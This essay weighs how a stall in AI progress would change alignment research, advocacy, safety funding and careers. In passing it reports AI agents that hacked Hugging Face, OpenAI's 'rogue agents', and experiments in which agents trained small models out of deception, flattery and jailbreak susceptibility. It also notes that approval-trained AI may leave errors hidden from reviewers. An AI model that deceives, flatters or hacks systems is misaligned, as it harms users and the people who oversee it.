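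### Who should plan for which timeline

*Timelines to what?* applies these ideas to someone deciding whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027. It uses Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, which is later than his forecast for AI itself. It gives decisions before 2029 three times the usual leverage and those after 2036 a third.

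| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In the example, the degree makes the student 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and has no effect after that. Without the leverage weights, the student gives up 15 points of impact and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worthwhile. With the weights, the student gives up 44 points and gains only about 17.

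The degree stops being the better choice once leverage before 2029 exceeds 1.2 times the later level. The essay's factor of three comes from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey and may, according to the essay, be completely wrong. The true factor would have to be much lower to favor the degree, but the example also assumes that the student could have started useful policy work at once.

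Someone who couldn't would lose much less from the two years. Delaney therefore thinks people with identical forecasts should plan for different dates. Staff at AI companies and officials in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones. Ord likewise wants people to specialise, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. A 17-year-old who wants to work on AI safety can do little about AGI in 2027, but could be running a research group by 2045.

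## Would a stall favour alignment research or advocacy?

A 17-year-old who hopes to run a research group by 2045 is assuming that research is the right thing to prepare for. She could instead learn to draft laws or campaign for a pause. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and advocacy is work to change what governments, companies or the public do about AI. A stall would help some kinds of each and hurt others, so the two categories are too broad to compare directly.

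Alignment researchers either work on present systems, for example by training a chatbot not to deceive its users, or develop theory that should still hold for whatever design comes next. Some advocates try to delay AI development through pauses, caps and waiting periods. Others build rules and institutions, such as standards, inspection agencies and treaties, and others spread concern among officials, engineers and the public. If AI stalls by itself, theory and rule-building become more valuable, while campaigns for delay lose most of their value. If campaigners caused the stall, campaigns for delay still matter because they have to keep it going.

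### What researchers could do with ten more years

Theory would probably gain the most from a stall. The best-known theoretical programme, agent foundations, is a search for general truths about anything that pursues goals, whatever it is made of. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the programme's methods, compares it to computer science, where a good definition of computation let people make progress on important questions without checking their results against real machines. An equally good definition of agency would apply to an AI designed in 2045 as well as to Claude. Nobody has one, and critics complain that the programme has produced no testable predictions about real systems. A ten-year stall would give theorists a fair chance to answer them.

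Researchers also need time to find their mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the ether, the invisible medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. An experiment in 1887 counted strongly against the ether, but it took special relativity, in 1905, to settle the matter. If alignment researchers had only two years left, they would not have time to correct a mistake that took 18 years to clear up.

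But time alone may not correct errors in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't deploy a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves. They have to study weaker systems and guess how far the results carry over. During a stall the dangerous system wouldn't exist, so theorists would have their 18 years but couldn't run the decisive test on it.

A stall would also give the field time to train more researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical safety researchers doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. If it kept doubling every three years, the field would do about 1,500 researcher-years of work in the two years from 2025, and about 24,000 in the ten years from 2025. Most of the benefit of a long stall would therefore come from people who haven't joined the field yet, provided there was funding to pay them.

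### Does the timeline matter for choosing research?

John Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argued that researchers can mostly ignore when AGI will arrive. By his estimate, it would take at most 18 months to build, test and deploy the field's best current idea. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should improve their understanding and look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For decisions about training new researchers, he extended the limit to about five years, because a brilliant beginner may need three to five years of study before contributing much.

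Wentworth's rule now leads to different advice than it did in 2022. By his reasoning, anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest dates should be getting today's best idea ready to use. His claim still applies to people who are confident of a long stall, and it implies that the stall's exact length doesn't matter for them.

Daniel Paleka, commenting on the post, objected that AGI's arrival date is closely tied to what the first dangerous AI will look like. AGI that arrives within ten years will probably resemble current models, but AGI that takes 10 to 30 years may not, and methods for reading the internal workings of transformers, the design behind today's language models, might fail completely on the design that replaces them. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but thought researchers should ask about it directly instead of arguing about dates.

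In principle he is right, but the date is one of the few clues anyone has, and it can also affect the design. Adam Jermyn, another commenter, imagined that humanity lost the ability to make chips. AGI would then take much longer to arrive, which would give people time to discover more efficient designs that nobody can build today. A researcher who knew that AI had stalled would therefore have a better idea of what to study, especially if they also knew why.

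Suppose a project on current systems is worth 10 if AGI uses today's approach and 2 if it doesn't, while a theory project is worth 5 either way.

| Situation | Chance that AGI uses today's approach | Value of work on present systems | Value of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI expected in 2028 | 90% | 9.2 | 5 |
| Stall caused by a chip shortage | 60% | 6.8 | 5 |
| Stall caused by a missing idea | 10% | 2.8 | 5 |

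With these invented numbers, work on present systems stays ahead until the chance falls below 37.5%. A stall would make current methods a bad bet if people such as LeCun or Sutton are right that AGI needs a different kind of system. Some current methods should still be useful even then. Tests that look only at how a system behaves don't depend on what is inside it, so they should last longer than interpretability tools.

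### Leaving the work for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* proposes that theoretical research might be useful even without a long stall, if AI systems can complete it. It adds that the clearer people make a line of research now, the better they can direct AI systems to it later. Without that clarity, people will depend more on the AI's own judgment about what is worth studying.

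Nikola Jurkovic replied that a company's AI workforce will pursue an agenda only if the company's leaders choose it, or if they defer to AI systems that do. Theorists would therefore need to win credibility inside the labs. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that no company stays ahead for long and outsiders can soon buy access to nearly the best models. Others answered that the companies own most of the compute and might stop selling their best models, a step some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have since discussed. A stall would strengthen Wentworth's argument, since outsiders catch up when the best models stop improving.

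Another objection was that deep theory takes time away from monitoring current models and working on policy. One commenter guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful. Nesov's argument doesn't rebut this, because it shows only that unfinished theory has some value, and a researcher choosing between projects needs to know how that value compares with the value of other work.

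An experiment run through Anthropic's fellowship programme comes close to testing whether AI agents doing research need human direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault to correct in a small language model. The ten faults included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

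The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults that the researchers tackled, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150.

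Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This counts less against Nesov than it seems to, because both sets of runs began with a survey of published research, and those years of human work are the kind of groundwork he wants people to leave behind. The contest between the agents and the human researchers was also uneven, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

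The larger limitation is that every fault in the experiment already had a benchmark, as the title of the paper version indicates: *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a similar distinction between empirical alignment research, which looks like the normal science people are fairly good at evaluating, and conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking hard about it. Bowkis and colleagues add that if developers train AI to win human approval, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten agents that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

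AI will therefore probably take over much of the work on present systems first, and people will have to do or check the theory for longer. If AI stalled at about its current level, that division of labour could last for years. This gives human researchers a further reason to move towards theory in a stall, even if today's designs survive.

### The 2022 case for buying time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that many alignment researchers should stop doing alignment research. They estimated that about 20% of researchers were working to slow AI down or make companies more cautious, and wanted that share to rise to roughly half.

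Their main reason was that a researcher who delays AGI by a year gives everyone in the field another year, while one who does research for a year adds only that year's work. They most valued extra time just before AGI, when the field would be largest, would know which design was about to become AGI, and could use AI assistants. A year of research with such assistants might be worth five to ten ordinary years. They also thought the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If so, a median researcher might do more good by delaying AGI to give the best ones more time than by doing research.

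Some of the work they had in mind was itself technical, such as Beth Barnes's project to test whether models were dangerous, which grew into METR. METR's report on Anthropic strengthened calls for a pause, so this kind of research can serve as advocacy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the world would get a lot worse if more people followed the advice. He feared that young people who spent their first years persuading others would stop thinking honestly about the problem, and that campaigners would be tempted to exaggerate. He also thought that telling people how powerful AI will be often makes them want to help build it. The usual example is Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 after becoming alarmed about AI. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, doubted that anyone the post persuaded to switch would be good at the new job, which requires understanding both the technology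 and the politics.

These objections are strongest against spreading concern, because the people who hear the message decide what to do about it. They are weaker against making rules, because enforcing a rule doesn't depend on inspiring people, though Habryka warns that badly designed safety laws can make things worse.

### How much delay must an advocate win?

The multiplier argument leads to a simple break-even:

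delay needed = working days given up ÷ number of alignment researchers.

In an illustrative field of 1,000 alignment researchers, one more person of average ability could do research for five years, or 1,250 working days. If she became an advocate instead, she would add as much research by delaying AGI by 1.25 working days, because each of the 1,000 researchers would get 1.25 more days. With the 600 technical researchers of 2025, she would need a delay of about 2.1 working days. If she were ten times as productive as the average researcher, she would need 12.5 working days in the field of 1,000.

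Larsen and colleagues estimated that an hour spent buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. In the illustrative field, that equals a delay of about two to six days in return for five years' work. They were already revising the estimate when they published it, so it deserves little weight.

The day after the post appeared, a reader called Linch gave the best-known reply in a comment on the forum version. Linch argued that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people working to make AI more capable, so buying time should naively be about a hundred times less efficient than doing alignment research.

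Linch didn't spell out the calculation, but one way to get the hundred is to imagine an advocate who persuades a single capabilities researcher to stop work for five years. If progress depends only on how many people are working on it, AI arrives later by

1,250 ÷ 30,000 = 0.042 working days,

or about 20 minutes. For 300 alignment researchers, that adds up to 12.5 days of research, a hundredth of what the advocate gave up. She would have to persuade a hundred people to break even, or 30 if the alignment field had grown to 1,000. Even that is optimistic, because companies could hire replacements or give the work to AI.

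The reply is therefore a good argument against trying to slow AI by persuading people one at a time, but a much weaker one against a law or agreement that binds all 30,000 at once. The size of the other side would then matter only because a larger industry can fight such a measure harder. It wouldn't change the value of a day of delay.

But the delay each advocate has to win, though short, adds up across a movement. If 500 people each have to win 1.25 working days of delay, the total is 625 working days, or two and a half years. The proposed 15% cap on research compute, which might delay an intelligence explosion by a year, would justify five years' work by only 200 of them. A six-week wait like the one Anthropic announced in November would justify the work of 24 if every company observed it, and far fewer if only one did.

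The answer also depends heavily on how much researchers differ in the useful work they produce. Suppose 300 people in a field of 1,000 switch from research to advocacy for five years, cutting the share doing research from 80% to the 50% that the 2022 post recommended. If all researchers are equally productive, the remaining 500 need three extra years to make up the lost work. If the 300 were producing only a tenth of the useful research, the others need less than seven extra months. The post's case depends on something like the second assumption, but Larsen and colleagues concede that it is extremely hard to tell which of the most promising junior researchers will turn out to be exceptional.

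The field has since moved in the direction they wanted. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, non-technical staff grew from 100 (25% of the field) in 2022 to 500 (45%) in 2025. Not all of them are trying to buy time, but someone who switches now should expect to achieve less than someone who switched in 2022.

Research can have a multiplier too. Someone who invents a method that makes 1,000 colleagues 0.1% more productive has added the equivalent of another researcher. In a stall, colleagues would use the method for many more years.

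### Why a stall makes delay cheap and rules valuable

An extra year is worth less to people who already have plenty of time. If each doubling of research time brings the same benefit, adding a year to a twelve-year wait is worth a fifth as much as adding one to a two-year wait. The advocate who needed 1.25 days would then need about six.

An advocate might also find it much harder to win any delay during a stall. A ban on large training runs has no effect while a chip shortage already prevents them. If AGI depends on an idea that no one will have until 2041, a six-month pause in 2028 probably wouldn't delay it. A year gained at the start of a stall would also be less valuable than the kind Larsen and colleagues described, when researchers would have near-AGI systems to study and AI assistants to help.

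Advocates could use a stall to prepare rules that would take effect when progress resumed. Treaties and inspectorates take years to set up, and officials could practise auditing companies' compute records before much depended on the result. Companies may also resist a limit less if they don't expect to reach it soon. But legislators could write rules for the wrong technology. California's compute threshold already misses most of the latest Claude models, and a fixed number would fit even less well after ten years of new methods. Advocates would therefore do better to build an institution that can revise its rules than to set a fixed threshold.

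*AGI timelines in governance* (Campos, 2022) sorts strategies by whether they are more promising if AGI arrives before 2030 or after. The percentages express confidence in that comparison, not chances of success.

| More promising if AGI arrives before 2030 | More promising if it arrives later |
|---|---|
| Promoting a security mindset in AI companies (85%) | General community building (90%) |
| Reaching senior researchers and motivated young people (80%) | Building a safety community in China (80%) |
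| Corporate governance (75%) | Coordinating with national governments (65%) |
| Not publicising AGI risk (60%) | |

The general pattern makes sense. If AGI is near, a handful of known companies will build it, and new laws may come too late to affect them. If it is further off, governments and many more companies may be competing, and China is more likely to lead, so private understandings among today's American companies would cover fewer of the competitors. The advice to keep quiet made sense while governments hadn't noticed AGI, but it was out of date by September 2026, when an American president signed an accord on "super intelligence".

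Campos was also 90% confident that compute would have more suppliers after 2030. If so, a long stall would give people time to write rules but make some of them harder to enforce, because inspectors can watch a few chipmakers more easily than dozens. Chip controls are therefore an exception, and advocates shouldn't postpone them even if they expect to have decades.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares international cooperation, a race for strategic advantage and a global moratorium. Cooperation works best if timelines are long and alignment is fairly easy. A moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or AGI is extremely close, but it is the least viable of the three. By that analysis, a stall should lead advocates to switch from campaigning for a halt to negotiating shared rules, unless they think alignment will still be very hard when the stall ends.

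### How the cause changes the answer

A moratorium lasts only as long as governments keep renewing and enforcing it. If one had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would last ten years on average. An advocate who spent ten years defending it and lowered the yearly risk to 9.99% would extend its expected life by about 2.5 working days. Across a field of 1,000 alignment researchers, that adds 2,500 days of research, about as many as she gave up by not doing research herself. If the whole movement could lower the risk to 8%, the moratorium would last two and a half years longer on average.

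If AGI instead depends on a missing idea that someone has a 10% chance of finding each year, the expected wait is the same. But the delay doesn't depend on the advocate's work, and she can do little to lower that chance unless she gets governments to restrict the research itself. So advocacy for delay keeps its value under a moratorium but loses nearly all of it when AGI is simply hard to build.

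A moratorium could become easier to maintain over time if rules and costs held back development without yearly votes, as they did for American nuclear power. A halt also makes research more valuable, because someone has to find out whether resuming would be safe.

The table compares the value of each kind of work in a stall with its value if AGI were a few years away. The entries are judgments, and "difficulty" means that AGI requires an idea researchers don't yet have. If AGI needs only much more of the same kind of progress, present designs are more likely to remain in use, and the first entry should be higher.

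| Work | Difficulty | Hardware shortage | War | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on present systems | Lower: AGI will probably use a new design | Slightly lower: designs may last, but scarce chips favour more efficient ones | Lower: secrecy keeps outsiders away from the best models | Higher: researchers can study existing models and help decide when to resume |
| Theory | Higher: it could apply to the new design and has time to mature | Higher: it needs time but few chips | Higher, if theorists are free to work: it needs few chips | Higher: AI may jump when the halt ends, leaving little time for tests |
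| Winning delay | Very low: campaigners can't make the idea harder to find | Low: the shortage already slows AI | Low: governments won't slow down while they are fighting | High: the halt ends if support for it does |
| Building rules and institutions | Higher: there is time, but the rules must suit unknown designs | Higher: inspectors can track scarce chips | Low until peace: enemies won't admit each other's inspectors | High: the halt needs inspectors and agreed conditions for ending |
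| Spreading concern | Lower: worry fades when AGI fails to appear | Lower: slow progress makes the danger seem remote | Low or harmful: leaders may want the weapon | High: voters must keep accepting the cost |

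## What would a stall do to the safety field's money, credibility and staff?

Theorists and rule-makers gain from a stall only if someone keeps paying them. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, estimates how much eleven funders give to AI safety. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but these totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total.

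That total is probably too high. The bulletin forecasts $1 billion for AI safety from Coefficient alone. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. If the other half went to AI safety, nothing would be left for farm animals, pandemics or its other causes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also warned in March that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

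### How much of the money depends on AI companies

Today's funding depends more on Meta's shares than on Anthropic's. Ben Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the couple also invested early in Anthropic but moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

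The next wave of money depends directly on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, made its first AI safety grants in 2026. In November Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. The price fell below $83 within a week (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). Nine days later it closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

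The table applies that closing price to the charitable commitments that Canelakes (2026) describes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Commitment | Value at $119.68 a share | Value after a 70% fall | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $101 billion | $30 billion | No timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by staff, plus the company's matching gifts | $96 billion | $29 billion | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
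| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $161 billion | $48 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders can't sell some shares for up to a year |

Most of this money will probably go to other causes, but even a small fraction would transform AI safety's budget.

### What a 70% fall would do to annual grants

Suppose Coefficient gives AI safety $600 million a year and the other funders give the amounts forecast in the bulletin. Anthropic's staff money pays out at 10% a year, the rate in a projection that TNW cites, and a tenth of the payout goes to AI safety. Then AI shares fall by 70%, and every funder cuts its grants in proportion to its losses. Coefficient's donors lose 40%, roughly what they lost in 2022. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the smaller funders lose 45%, assuming half their money is in AI shares and the rest falls by 20%.

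| Source | Grants before ($ million a year) | Grants after |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 600 | 360 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 75 |
| Longview and smaller funders | 540 | 300 |
| Anthropic staff and matching gifts | 960 | 290 |
| Total | 2,350 | 1,020 |

In a stall, grants would fall by 57%, compared with 47% if the Anthropic money had never arrived. The field would still have nearly twice as much money as in 2025. The harm would come from commitments made at the peak, because organisations would have hired staff they could no longer pay.

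What happened in 2022 suggests that the cuts might be smaller. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, reported that its available assets had fallen by about 40%, and it cut a planned $500 million for global health charities to $350 million. Yet *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* shows that its total grants rose from about $400 million to over $650 million. NunoSempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, plotted its yearly grants against Moskovitz's wealth and saw little correlation. A foundation that spends a small part of its assets each year can keep up its grants when those assets fall, but hundreds of individual donors at Anthropic might give less.

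The worse shock that year was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had been a large donor to AI safety. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who lost this funding to apply to it, but its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that it would have to fund a smaller share of applicants. Some FTX grantees also had to worry about returning money they had received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the view that recipients of Anthropic staff's donations wouldn't face this problem, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

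Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash*, used option prices to put the chance of Nvidia's shares halving within a year at about 15%. On similar assumptions, the chance of a 70% fall is only 2% to 4%. A long stall would make such a fall much more likely, though. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $119.68 a share, investors are paying over 30 times its annualised revenue, a price that only enormous growth would justify. After a 70% fall they would still be paying nine or ten times revenue, which is a lot for a company that has stopped growing. But a stall doesn't guarantee a crash, because Anthropic could keep growing if more firms adopted its existing models.

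A smaller annual budget would also last for more years. Two years at $2.35 billion pay for $4.7 billion of work, while ten years at $1.02 billion pay for $10.2 billion. Todd makes the related point that donors who hold AI shares have more to give when AI is advancing quickly and the danger is near, and less when there is more time.

### Would people stop listening?

Todd also expected a crash to damage the field's reputation. People who had warned loudly about AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and laws would be harder to pass for some years because the issue would seem less urgent. He didn't think this reaction would be rational, since a halving of AI share prices might add only a couple of years to his forecast.

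Critics can already hold short timelines against the people they call "doomers". Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes them as believing that computers might take over in as little as three to five years. If AI development stalled, the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be even easier to mock by 2035.

Past warnings that failed to come true on time have had mixed effects. In 1976 American officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Some people developed a rare form of paralysis after the injection, and the head of the government's disease agency lost his job. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and opponents of environmental rules still quote him.

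Other forecasters recovered after a missed prediction or a ridiculed warning. In 1985 seismologists gave a 95% chance that a moderate earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, by 1993. It struck in 2004, and the instruments they had installed for it were still running and recorded it in unusual detail. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and many researchers ridiculed the decision. But by late 2023 governments were holding a summit on the dangers of AI.

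These few cases can't show how often a missed date ruins a reputation. But in one of the two recoveries the earthquake finally came, and in the other AI got much better. In a long stall, nothing so dramatic would happen to vindicate the people who gave the warning, which should worry anyone expecting a stall.

But existing AI would continue to do harm. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need to be AGI, and models with similar abilities would become cheaper and more widely available during a stall. Politicians also have other reasons to act. In *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, Tangermann (2026) notes that lawmakers who campaigned against data centres will take control of Congress in early 2027. A crash would also leave AI companies with less money for lobbying.

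Todd's prediction therefore seems right about laws that depend on AGI being near, such as a pause or a limit on training, but less convincing about security standards and incident reports. Still, politicians who are angry about electricity bills or lost savings won't necessarily pass laws that help with alignment. In 2002, after the dot-com crash and the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress tightened the rules on company accounts because bad accounts had just hurt people.

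If a moratorium caused the stall, the people who warned about AI would already have persuaded governments. They would then face a similar problem to the engineers who fixed the "millennium bug" in computers before 2000. So little went wrong afterwards that many people concluded there had never been a danger.

### People who planned for a near deadline

The evidence about careers is mostly individual stories. In 2025 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. That year an MIT student, fearing that AGI would arrive before she graduated, left and took a job at the Center for AI Safety. Transformer describes a safety researcher who gave $129,000, more than his year's income, mostly to political candidates who support AI safety. These cases don't show how common such choices are,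 and the researcher may have had ample savings.

The personal losses from a stall are easier to estimate. Someone who stops saving $10,000 a year for ten years ends up with about $126,000 less, if the savings would have earned 5% a year after inflation. Someone who skipped a degree can still get one later, but may find it harder at 35 with a family.

Most of the people who lost their jobs in a crash would be recent recruits, and much of the benefit of a long stall depends on them. In 2025 the field had about 1,100 people and $550 million, or $500,000 per person, including compute and other expenses. At that rate, the $2.35 billion budget in the example would support 4,700 people, and the budget after the crash would support about 2,000.

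Some experienced people would become easier to hire. Coefficient Giving says it competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. A commenter on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests a crash would leave many AI researchers looking for work, and that some could move into safety. The field could then hire more people than its reduced budget would otherwise allow, if it had kept enough senior staff to supervise them.

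### Spreading investments

Donors could protect the field by selling some of their AI shares. Suppose a fund has $10 billion. In a crash, its AI shares fall by 70% and its other investments by 20%. If AGI arrives, its AI shares rise tenfold and its other investments keep their value.

| Share of fund in AI | After a crash | If AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| All | $3 billion | $100 billion |
| Half | $5.5 billion | $55 billion |
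| None | $8 billion | $10 billion |

If AGI arrives soon, selling half leaves the fund with 45% less than if it had kept everything, and selling everything leaves it with 90% less. When a reader urged donors to sell, Todd similarly estimated that even a fund tracking the whole stock market would give up over 90% of the returns from AI shares, because AI companies start as a small part of the market.

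That loss matters only if the fund could have used the money. One of Todd's readers objected that AI shares might soar only months before a catastrophe. A fund that can usefully spend $5 billion before AGI arrives loses nothing by selling half its shares, unless it also wants money for the years afterwards. Another reader pointed out that people who are pessimistic about alignment should want investments that do well if AI slows down, because success is more likely in that case.

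Selling Anthropic shares would also reduce donors' conflict of interest, since a donor whose fortune is in those shares would lose a lot of money if a campaign for a pause succeeded. Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach groups such as PauseAI. METR, whose staff assessed Anthropic's progress, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives.

### Reserves and several funders

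An organisation with an annual income of $10 million could build a $10 million reserve by saving a fifth of its income for five years. If its income then halved, the reserve would let it keep spending $8 million a year for a little over three years. If AGI arrived after only two years of saving, $4 million that could have paid for research would be unspent. The organisation could avoid part of that loss by agreeing in advance which signs of imminent AGI would make it spend the reserve.

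The main drawback of having several funders is the staff time needed for more applications and reports. The head of one animal charity told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several protects an organisation if one fails, as FTX did, but helps less in a crash. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of a safety research group. Three of them depend on fortunes from Facebook, Google and Skype, and an AI industry body backs a fourth.

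### Probabilities and policies that don't need AGI

Giving forecasts as probabilities is the easiest way to protect the field's credibility against a stall. A person who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 isn't proved wrong if it doesn't. But if AGI is close, a 40% chance may alarm fewer people than a flat prediction of 2030. Someone who believes the chance is 90% should still say so, and accept the loss of credibility if AGI doesn't arrive. People also tend to drop the probabilities when they repeat a forecast, and a title such as *AI 2027* leaves them out altogether.

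Advocates can also favour policies that today's AI already justifies, such as outside audits, better security and reports of serious incidents. The case for these policies doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so a stall wouldn't weaken it. But if AGI arrives soon, the policies may be far too weak, and legislators who have just passed one AI law may not want to write another. An advocate who expects AGI in 2028 could reasonably focus mostly on stricter limits and still ask for audits, which those limits would need anyway.

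### Keeping some people on slow work

If AGI arrived soon, people working on theory, training and institutions that take a decade to build would contribute little. If they made up a fifth of the field, new recruits would replace them in about a year at the recent rate of growth, which doubles the field every three years. Losing a year's growth would be serious if AGI were two years away but minor if it were six.

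A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* thinks the field is still too small to hedge much, and that a few hundred people can reasonably concentrate on a possibility almost nobody else is preparing for. That argument weakens as the field grows.

Coefficient Giving already spreads its AI grants across work that seems useful in many futures, and has a separate team preparing for short timelines. For several years its chief executive, Alexander Berger, half expected AI to slow down. He admits that people who expected AGI soon have predicted recent progress much better than he did.
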